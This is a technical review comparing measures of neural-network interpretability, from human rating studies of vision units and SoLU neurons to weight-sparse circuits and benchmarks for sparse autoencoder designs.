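Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, come closer to a proper before-and-after test. They start with a formula that predicts loan defaults by raising 42 inputs to various powers and multiplying them together. They then simplify the formula in different ways and test each simplified version as a separate classifier. This avoids the mismatch in tree regularization, where people read one model while another makes the predictions.

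Their small example uses three inputs: the share of available credit a person uses (power 1.4), months employed (−0.9) and age (−0.4). A scorecard gives 5 points for high credit use, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age. An older applicant who uses a lot of credit and has just started a job gets 8 points. A tally counts the conditions that apply, which gives this applicant 2. A directional rule keeps the exact input values but replaces each power with 1 or −1, so all three inputs matter equally.

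The directional rule changes the order of the applicants, unlike Chen's smooth curve. The researchers derive a formula for how much. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the logarithms of the old and new scores, then for normally distributed data

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of pairs of applicants that keep their order minus the share that swap. If the logarithms of the three inputs are independent and vary equally, $\rho$ is 0.91 and $\tau$ is about 0.73. About one pair in seven would swap places, even though a correlation of 0.91 sounds high.

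On four financial datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that dropping the weakest inputs did almost no harm. Simpler rules could still predict defaults or fraud well even as their rankings diverged from the original formula's. A bank that only needs a good classifier could adopt such a rule, but a bank that keeps the original formula and uses the rule to explain it would give applicants inaccurate reasons.

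People rated the simplified versions as more readable, and the form they preferred depended on whether they worked in finance or in AI research. These ratings don't measure understanding.

Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, measured how accurately people predicted algorithms' outputs. They varied whether an algorithm was compact and whether it met two other conditions, which they call availability and alignment. People predicted 85% of outputs correctly when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it did not. Compactness had no statistically significant effect alone or with only one of the other conditions.

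## Comparing networks by how readable their parts are

A scorecard or a short decision tree can't do most of what a large neural network can. To compare how interpretable two large networks are, researchers usually sample units from each and check how many they can understand. This tests only the parts, since a person could understand every unit and still not know how the units work together.

### Choosing between two images

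*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compares nine image networks. The oldest and smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the others were wider, deeper or made of different building blocks. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of the usual one million, and one was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input.

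Participants saw two sets of nine reference images on opposite sides of the screen, one set that strongly activates a unit and one that activates it very little. They had to pick which of two new images, shown between the sets, activates the unit more. If all nine strongly activating images contain wheels and only one of the new images does, that image is the obvious choice. Guessing gives a score of 50%. The strongly activating references were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit responds strongly.

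The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. In all, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' accuracy at classifying images varied much more, from about 60% to 85%, but people did no better on the units of the more accurate networks. People did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that using a larger network, a larger dataset, a different architecture or a different training scheme did not make units more interpretable.

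The effect of training scheme is less clear than that conclusion suggests. When the reference images were synthetic, people did significantly better on the network trained to resist deliberate changes than on the ordinary version of the same network. However, synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply, almost to 50% with synthetic references, and units that were easy in the original test were not necessarily easy in this one. People had mostly learned what makes a unit respond most strongly, and explanations that language models write from a feature's strongest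 examples have the same weakness.

### Replacing the people with a similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Their Machine Interpretability Score is based on the same two-choice task. In simplified form, if $s^+(q)$ is a new image's average similarity to the strongly activating references and $s^-(q)$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, the program computes

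$$\Delta(q) = s^+(q) - s^-(q)$$

for both new images and favors the one with the higher value. Suppose a picture of a bicycle has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while a picture of a lake has 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program picks the bicycle. A unit gets a high score if this comparison reliably favors the right image.

The score correlated well with the human results, and the researchers validated its predictions in a new experiment with people. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the project's page of interactive charts, reports that the score reproduces the human ranking of the networks. Matching that ranking is a weak test of the score, because most of the differences between the nine networks were not statistically significant. Predicting which individual units people find easy is a harder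 test, since units differ widely even within one network.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared an earlier measure of this kind, an image-similarity measure called LPIPS, with the human responses that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had collected. LPIPS matched people's responses on a network's early layers but less well on later ones, so the rest of the paper's analysis covers only an early layer. LPIPS may have worked less well on later layers because units there often respond to kinds of objects, and two pictures of the same kind of object can look quite different.

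An automatic score lets researchers test far more units than people could judge. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the score showed that differences between networks come mainly from a minority of very uninterpretable units. The 2024 study linked these units to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A small sample can easily miss such a difference. If the share of these units is 5 percentage points higher in one network than in another, a sample of 84 units would contain only about four more of them.

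### Right answers by elimination

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the two-choice test. A participant who has no idea what activates a unit may still notice that one of the new images resembles the weakly activating references, and pick the other. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one of Zimmermann's networks, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on another, a vision transformer.

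With the original references, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting each network's baseline leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for the transformer, which reverses the order. The reversal is uncertain, because the corrected scores are only about four points apart and each baseline has a margin of error of about two points. But the control does show that a three-point difference in the original test is weak evidence of which network is more interpretable. The Machine Interpretability Score may have the same flaw, since the program can also pick an image because it looks unlike the weak references.

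Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with a clicking task, so participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong image. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the researchers selected those that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 images.

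A heatmap of the new image determines the score. If $p$ is the share of pixels with lower activation than the one the participant clicked, and $p_\mu$ is the share below the image's average activation, a click above the average scores

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

and a click below it scores $0.5\,p/p_\mu$. For a feature that is active in a small spot, 80% of pixels might be below the average. A click at the 90th percentile would then score 0.75.

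Clicking on a pixel of average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues describe this score as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below average activation. That average is 0.35 in this example and 0.5 when half the pixels are below average. The true chance level therefore still depends on how concentrated a network's features are.

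The researchers analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Some of these came from a second task, in which participants described features in words and rated their confidence. The table gives the median clicking score out of 100 and the average confidence on a five-point scale.

| Network | Clicking score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, standard size | 86 | 3.61 |
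| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 3.68 |

The supervised networks learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. All four scored below the supervised network of the same size, and a network's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest clicking score, so their confidence was again a poor measure of their understanding.

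Features that were active in small areas tended to be easier to interpret. They also have the lowest true chance level, so correcting for it would probably widen the gap between them and the other features. A larger uncertainty is whether a poor score is due to the network or the autoencoder, because the test covers only one autoencoder's features for each network's final output.

### An activation function that makes neurons compete

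Zimmermann's first study ends with the advice that networks will not become more interpretable unless someone designs them to be. Anthropic had tried this with language models a year earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that converts a neuron's input into its activation. The usual function treats each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

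$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, SoLU leaves those values roughly unchanged, but if all four inputs are 1, it reduces each to a quarter. SoLU therefore encourages a network to represent a concept with one strongly active neuron instead of spreading it over several.

A network that used SoLU alone performed like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The resulting networks performed as well as ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

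Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which network each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "the word apple" or "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each of five ordinary networks and 60 from each network's SoLU counterpart.

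In networks with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest pair of networks, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. This difference of about five neurons out of 60 could easily be chance. The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank, but they suggest that neurons in larger networks may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes.

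This is a better test of improvement than the early work on small models, because the networks performed equally well and the raters did not know which version they were judging. The raters disagreed about ordinary neurons, with one of the three finding about 20% readable and the other two about 40%, but all three found about 60% of SoLU neurons readable. A 16-layer network with the extra layer normalization but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two versions, so some of the gain did not come from SoLU.

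Elhage and colleagues also suspect that SoLU hides some features instead of making them readable. SoLU shrinks activity that is spread across many neurons, but the layer normalization that follows can enlarge it again, so the network can still use it. The raters would not have seen this activity because they judged the activations before normalization. One researcher sorted about 1,000 text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that its weak activations were much more likely to be on unrelated text after normalization than before. The researcher was not blinded and examined only one neuron, but hidden features would explain why the normalization restored performance.

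In a note added later, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, which covers only strong activations. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active has one meaning in general. They were especially doubtful about this in networks designed to have readable strong activations. SoLU favors strong activations over weak ones, so it may have made the activations that raters saw more readable without improving the weaker ones as much.

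### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

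For their measure, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as neurons, and the connections between them. The program held all other nodes at their average activation, so they could not respond to the input. The score is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, and does not depend on anyone's judgment of a neuron.

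The circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full network severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, which is evidence that the network used them.

Counting connections favors sparse models. Suppose a task needs ten neurons that take input from ten other nodes. In an ordinary network, every neuron connects to every node, so the circuit has 100 connections. If each neuron in a sparse network takes input from only two nodes, the circuit has 20. Counting connections is reasonable because someone trying to understand the ordinary circuit would have to deal with all 100. But sparse training removes connections by design, much as tree regularization shortens decision paths, and fewer connections need not mean that a person understands the circuit.

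Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for this reason, and they worked out three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies the quotation mark's type to the end of the text.

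Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, so they predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake they had not yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size would be. However, the prediction covers only one task, and the researchers had built the model themselves.

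At a fixed total size, a sparser model has simpler circuits but predicts code less well. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Comparing models that predict equally well does not account for the extra computing needed to train the sparse ones.

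*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares networks by how interpretable their individual weights are. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed its tests for having an explanation, far more than in ordinary models. The paper also counts weights of zero as trivially interpretable. In a model where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this alone would make 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the share of nonzero weights that pass is more informative.

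### How many neurons were readable already

SoLU and weight-sparse training are both responses to the belief that the neurons of ordinary networks are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this belief is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons. That project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

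A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. If a neuron had positive activations on text about cooking and negative ones on text about tennis, counting by pole would give two units that each respond to one topic, while counting by neuron would give one unit that responds to two unrelated topics.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons start with a narrow pattern and grow into related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the final examples might call them unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known image neuron that responds to both cats and cars, attributing its response to a V shape they share. Elhage and colleagues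 had used a similar neuron as an example of one that responds to unrelated concepts, though they could not rule out a deeper connection.

People are good at finding connections once they look for them, so a useful control would be to mix examples from two randomly chosen neurons and see how often raters still describe them as having a single function.

Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and is only a rough guide. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

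Part of Cammarata's evidence seems to conflict with the two-choice experiments. Cammarata retrained GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Zimmermann's participants, however, did no better on later architectures than on GoogLeNet. Both results may be right, because Zimmermann's scores average over many layers and come from laypeople who saw only a few images. Running the clicking test on the last layer of both versions would check this more directly.

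In the Goodfire companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) group a neuron's activity by which earlier parts of the network activate the neuron and which later parts use its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons in the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect.

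AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. With these descriptions, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are easy to reject, as they are in detection scoring for SAE features, so another test by Tigges and colleagues is more informative. They switched a neuron off and then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

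Two weeks later, Anthropic published its own study of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

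| Study | What it counts | What counts as readable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, ordinary networks | Neurons | One rule explains 80% of the strongest activations | About 35% |
| Cammarata | Poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons | One mode has all or nearly all of the effect | A majority |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron is active | The neuron does not add two unrelated concepts at once | About 99% or more |

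These results contradict each other less than they seem to. The "John" neuron would probably fail the first test, because no simple rule about the input covers both kinds of text, but it passes the last one. A neuron also adds the same pattern to the output whenever it is active, though the pattern can be stronger, weaker or reversed, so its output is bound to be more consistent than its inputs.

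The rule for counting a neuron as readable limits how much improvement a new design can show. SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from 35% to 60%, a gain of 25 points. Under a rule that already counted 90% as readable, no design could gain more than 10 points. Elhage's comparison is still informative because the same people applied the same rule to both networks, but the difference between Elhage's 35% and Cammarata's 90% would not measure progress between 2022 and 2026.

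Neurons can also be useful even when no one has settled how many of them are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Even with one agreed measure, a comparison between small and large networks can depend on whether the result is given as a share of neurons or as a count. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and took this as evidence that few neurons matter at any one time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed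 fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which makes the largest look the most interpretable by share. However, because the largest model has so many more neurons, it needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, and anyone tracing a prediction by hand would have to read them all.

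## Comparing sparse autoencoder designs

Redesigning a network, as Elhage's and Gao's teams did, requires training it again, which is very expensive for a large model. Training a new SAE costs much less because the language model stays unchanged. Researchers have therefore proposed many SAE designs, and they often claim that the new designs' features are easier to interpret.

The usual evidence for a new design is how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations with a given number of active features. One way to measure accuracy is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text:

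$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $H$ is the model's prediction error when it runs on its original activations, on the SAE's reconstruction of them, or on zeros. If these errors are 2.0, 2.1 and 12, the SAE recovers (12 − 2.1)/(12 − 2.0), or 99%, of the performance lost by zeroing the activations.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee readable features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. It could do this by having a separate feature for every possible input, but nobody would learn anything from those features.

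### Eight tests and seven designs

SAEBench adds seven tests to the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction:

- Auto-interpretability scores explanations of features with a form of detection.
- Sparse probing checks whether one feature, or a handful, can identify a property such as a text's sentiment.
- The absorption test looks for gaps in general features, such as a "starts with S" feature that stays silent on "short" because a feature for that word has taken over.
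- RAVEL is the Paris-and-Japan editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used.
- The unlearning test suppresses features related to biology and checks that the model gets worse at biology questions but not at other subjects.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which profession and gender always go together. The program removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
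- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognizing one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare them on Gemma 2 2B. The design that stood out was the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct the activations with all its features together. A Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 features might also have to do it with just the first 2,048, and again with the first 8,192. Training adds up the errors:

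$$\sum_m \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. The smallest group has no room for a feature for every specific word, so it has to learn general ones that cover many cases.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) when between 40 and 200 features were active per token. They did slightly worse than some other designs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, so a researcher who looked only at that trade-off would have rejected them. Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at separating concepts as they grew larger, while most other designs got worse.

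Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead with more than 200 active features, and their advantage on SCR disappeared on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model may not represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work. The five measures overlap, since four concern whether an SAE keeps related concepts apart. They do not include auto-interpretability, the most direct measure of whether a feature is readable.

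### How one paper supports its claim

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption without the loss in reconstruction, and also to reduce splitting, in which several narrow features divide up one concept. They blame both problems on training that controls sparsity one input at a time.

Suppose a concept is present with a strength of 1 on 100 tokens. One feature could cover all of them, or two features with nearly the same direction could cover 50 each. In both cases one feature is active per token and the activations add up to 100, so the usual penalties don't favor either arrangement. C2R adds a penalty for each feature $i$ and the feature $j$ whose direction is most similar:

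$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

Here $\lVert z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of feature $i$'s squared activations over a batch of tokens. If that sum is 100 and one feature accounts for all of it, the part in brackets is √100, or 10. If two features split the sum equally, that part is √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so training favors the single feature. The weight $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions. It is near zero for unrelated features, which keeps the penalty from merging them.

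Jin and colleagues added this penalty to BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features. They compared the result with plain BatchTopK, Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE, which penalizes similar directions regardless of how active the features are. The table gives averages over five training runs of each design, with 95% confidence intervals for the last two columns.

| Design | Reconstruction | Auto-interpretability | Absorption (lower is better) |
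|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |

C2R clearly reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK. Its advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the intervals overlap. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. But the auto-interpretability scores are almost identical. The paper's abstract describes the method as enhancing interpretability, while its results section correctly reports that the score did not change significantly.

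The score probably misses absorption for the reason that Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test exposed: random inactive texts seldom fall into a feature's gaps.

A bad SAE can also score high on auto-interpretability. In one variant, Jin and colleagues removed the weight $\rho_{ij}$, so the penalty applied to unrelated features too. The reconstruction score fell from 0.963 to 0.844, but auto-interpretability rose to 0.987, the highest in that comparison, so choosing a design by auto-interpretability alone would have favored this variant. Perhaps this SAE kept what was easy to describe and lost the rest.

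### Three annotators and 30 features

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the judge that predicted which texts would activate a feature. To check it, Jin and colleagues had three people each do the whole task for 30 features, reading the same activating texts as the language model, writing an explanation, and predicting which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. On average, each person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The scores people gave the features correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

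The baseline for agreement depends on how often the judge answered "no", which the paper does not report. In the paper's printed example, six of the 15 texts contain the word "round" or "circular", which the explanation describes. If the judge picked those six, someone who said "no" to every text would agree with it 60% of the time. Agreement of 97.3% is well above that and is good evidence that GPT-5-mini does this task much as people do.

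The correlation is lower because most features score near the top of the scale, so a few different answers can change their ranking. The estimate is also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.74 across 30 features has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87.

This check supports the judge, but it cannot show that one design is more interpretable than another. The 30 features came from BatchTopK and C2R SAEs at five levels of sparsity, about three per SAE, and the paper does not report separate human scores for the two designs. In a single-run comparison, C2R scored 0.924 and BatchTopK 0.921. Each score is based on 1,920 predictions (128 features with 15 texts each), so the designs differ by about six predictions. At the rate found in the human check, people would disagree with the judge on about 52 of the 1,920.

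The people and the language model also took the same test, with the same easy random texts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the test is good.

### The smallest difference worth believing

Most new SAE designs differ from older ones by small amounts, so researchers need to know how much a score varies when the SAE stays the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, ran six of its measures five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, changing only the random choices in each test. One of the six was a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

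| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

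The last column follows from the standard deviation, $s$. The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does, by a factor of √2. For a 95% test with $s$ estimated from only five runs, statisticians multiply by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For auto-interpretability, 3.93 × 0.004 is about 0.016. If two SAEs score 0.84 and 0.85 in one run each, the difference of 0.01 is smaller than that, so it doesn't show that the second SAE is better.

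Averaging several runs of the test on each SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, three runs per SAE reduce it to about 0.009, and five to about 0.006. (The paper's own figures are lower, but they don't match its formula.) Testing more features also lowers the threshold. The 0.016 figure applies to scores based on 1,000 features. With 200 features on another SAE, the standard deviation was 0.010, which would put the threshold at about 0.04. Jin and colleagues used only 128 features.

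These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Retraining a design from a different random start produces a different SAE, which may score higher or lower. A claim about a design, rather than one SAE, therefore needs several training runs, as in Jin's table.

In another experiment, Chanin replaced a trained SAE's weights with random numbers and adjusted it to have the same number of active features. Its auto-interpretability score fell only from 0.790 to 0.694. That gap of about 0.1 is roughly six times the smallest reliable difference on a full-sized test, which leaves little room to distinguish SAEs at the top of the scale. Shuffling the decoder, which gives each feature another feature's direction, left the score at 0.790 because the test doesn't use the directions.

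### Data with known features

Chanin also tested whether the measures are valid. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so this test used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

That dataset starts with 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program selects which features are active, gives each a strength and adds them up. On average, 34 are active at once. Some features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAE receives only the sums and has to recover the features from them. Researchers can then check whether its directions match the true ones and whether its features are active at the right times.

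Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best overall, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit, which picks active features one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its learned features got worse, which suggests that it relied on accidental overlaps. This supports SAEBench's conclusion that reconstruction is a poor guide to the quality of features.

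No design came close to perfect, even though the data fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly. On a scale where 1 means every feature is active at exactly the right times, the best Matryoshka SAEs scored about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the correct answers scored 0.97.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data and checked whether each SAEBench measure ranked them by how well their directions matched the true ones. The original kind of sparse probing mostly did. With 16 features per probe, its rank correlation with the true ranking was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the task. But nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest task, so the measure could hardly distinguish good SAEs from better ones there.

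TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting, no better than chance. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when the test removed 10 features, but −0.64 when it removed 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 features removed, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. When Chanin varied the artificial data, the correlation for SCR ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each of these checks used only five trained SAEs.

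This test could not include auto-interpretability, because the artificial features are random directions with no meaning in words for a language model to explain. It also could not include RAVEL, which needs a real language model. Both measures passed Chanin's test of repeatability, but nobody has checked them against known features in this way.

### Scores during training

Chanin also tested SAEs throughout their training on Gemma 2 2B, assuming that scores on a good measure should rise as an SAE learns. TPP and SCR scores both fell when the tests removed 500 features, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores also fell for two of four SAEs when the test removed only 10 features. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from artificial data, because an SAE could get worse at one thing while improving overall, but it supports the same conclusion. Chanin recommends that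 researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

The other measures did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin compared the rankings that different measures gave two groups of four SAEs. One group mixed BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs with either 50 or 100 active features. The other contained only Matryoshka SAEs, which differed in how many nested groups each training step used. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 in the mixed group and 0.08 in the Matryoshka-only group. Even within sparse probing, the rankings for one feature and for ten had a correlation of −0.4.

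A correlation near zero does not prove that the measures are bad, because the four similar SAEs may be about equally good, leaving no correct ranking to agree on. But Chanin trained each of the four variants three times, and only seven of 34 scores could reliably distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two were versions of the larger sparse-probing test, and one was RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine others, including several versions of SCR and TPP, each round of training produced a different winner, so if a researcher trained each variant only once, the winner would depend mostly on luck.

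These results weaken SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs but do not overturn it. Matryoshka SAEs led on five measures, including SCR and TPP. The SCR comparison removed 20 features, a setting where SCR still correlated positively with the truth on the main artificial dataset, so that result may still be informative. Their lead on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, also appears in Jin's five training runs. The artificial data also support the design without using any of SAEBench's measures.

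### Whether readable features are more useful

Developers often want to use features as well as interpret them. One use is steering, in which a program adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while the model generates text. For example, strengthening a feature for cake should make the model write about cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher auto-interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For steering they used AxBench, in which a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

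$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as happens when a model repeats the word "cake" forever.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the relationship was weak (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298). This means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of all possible pairs, where chance would give 50%.

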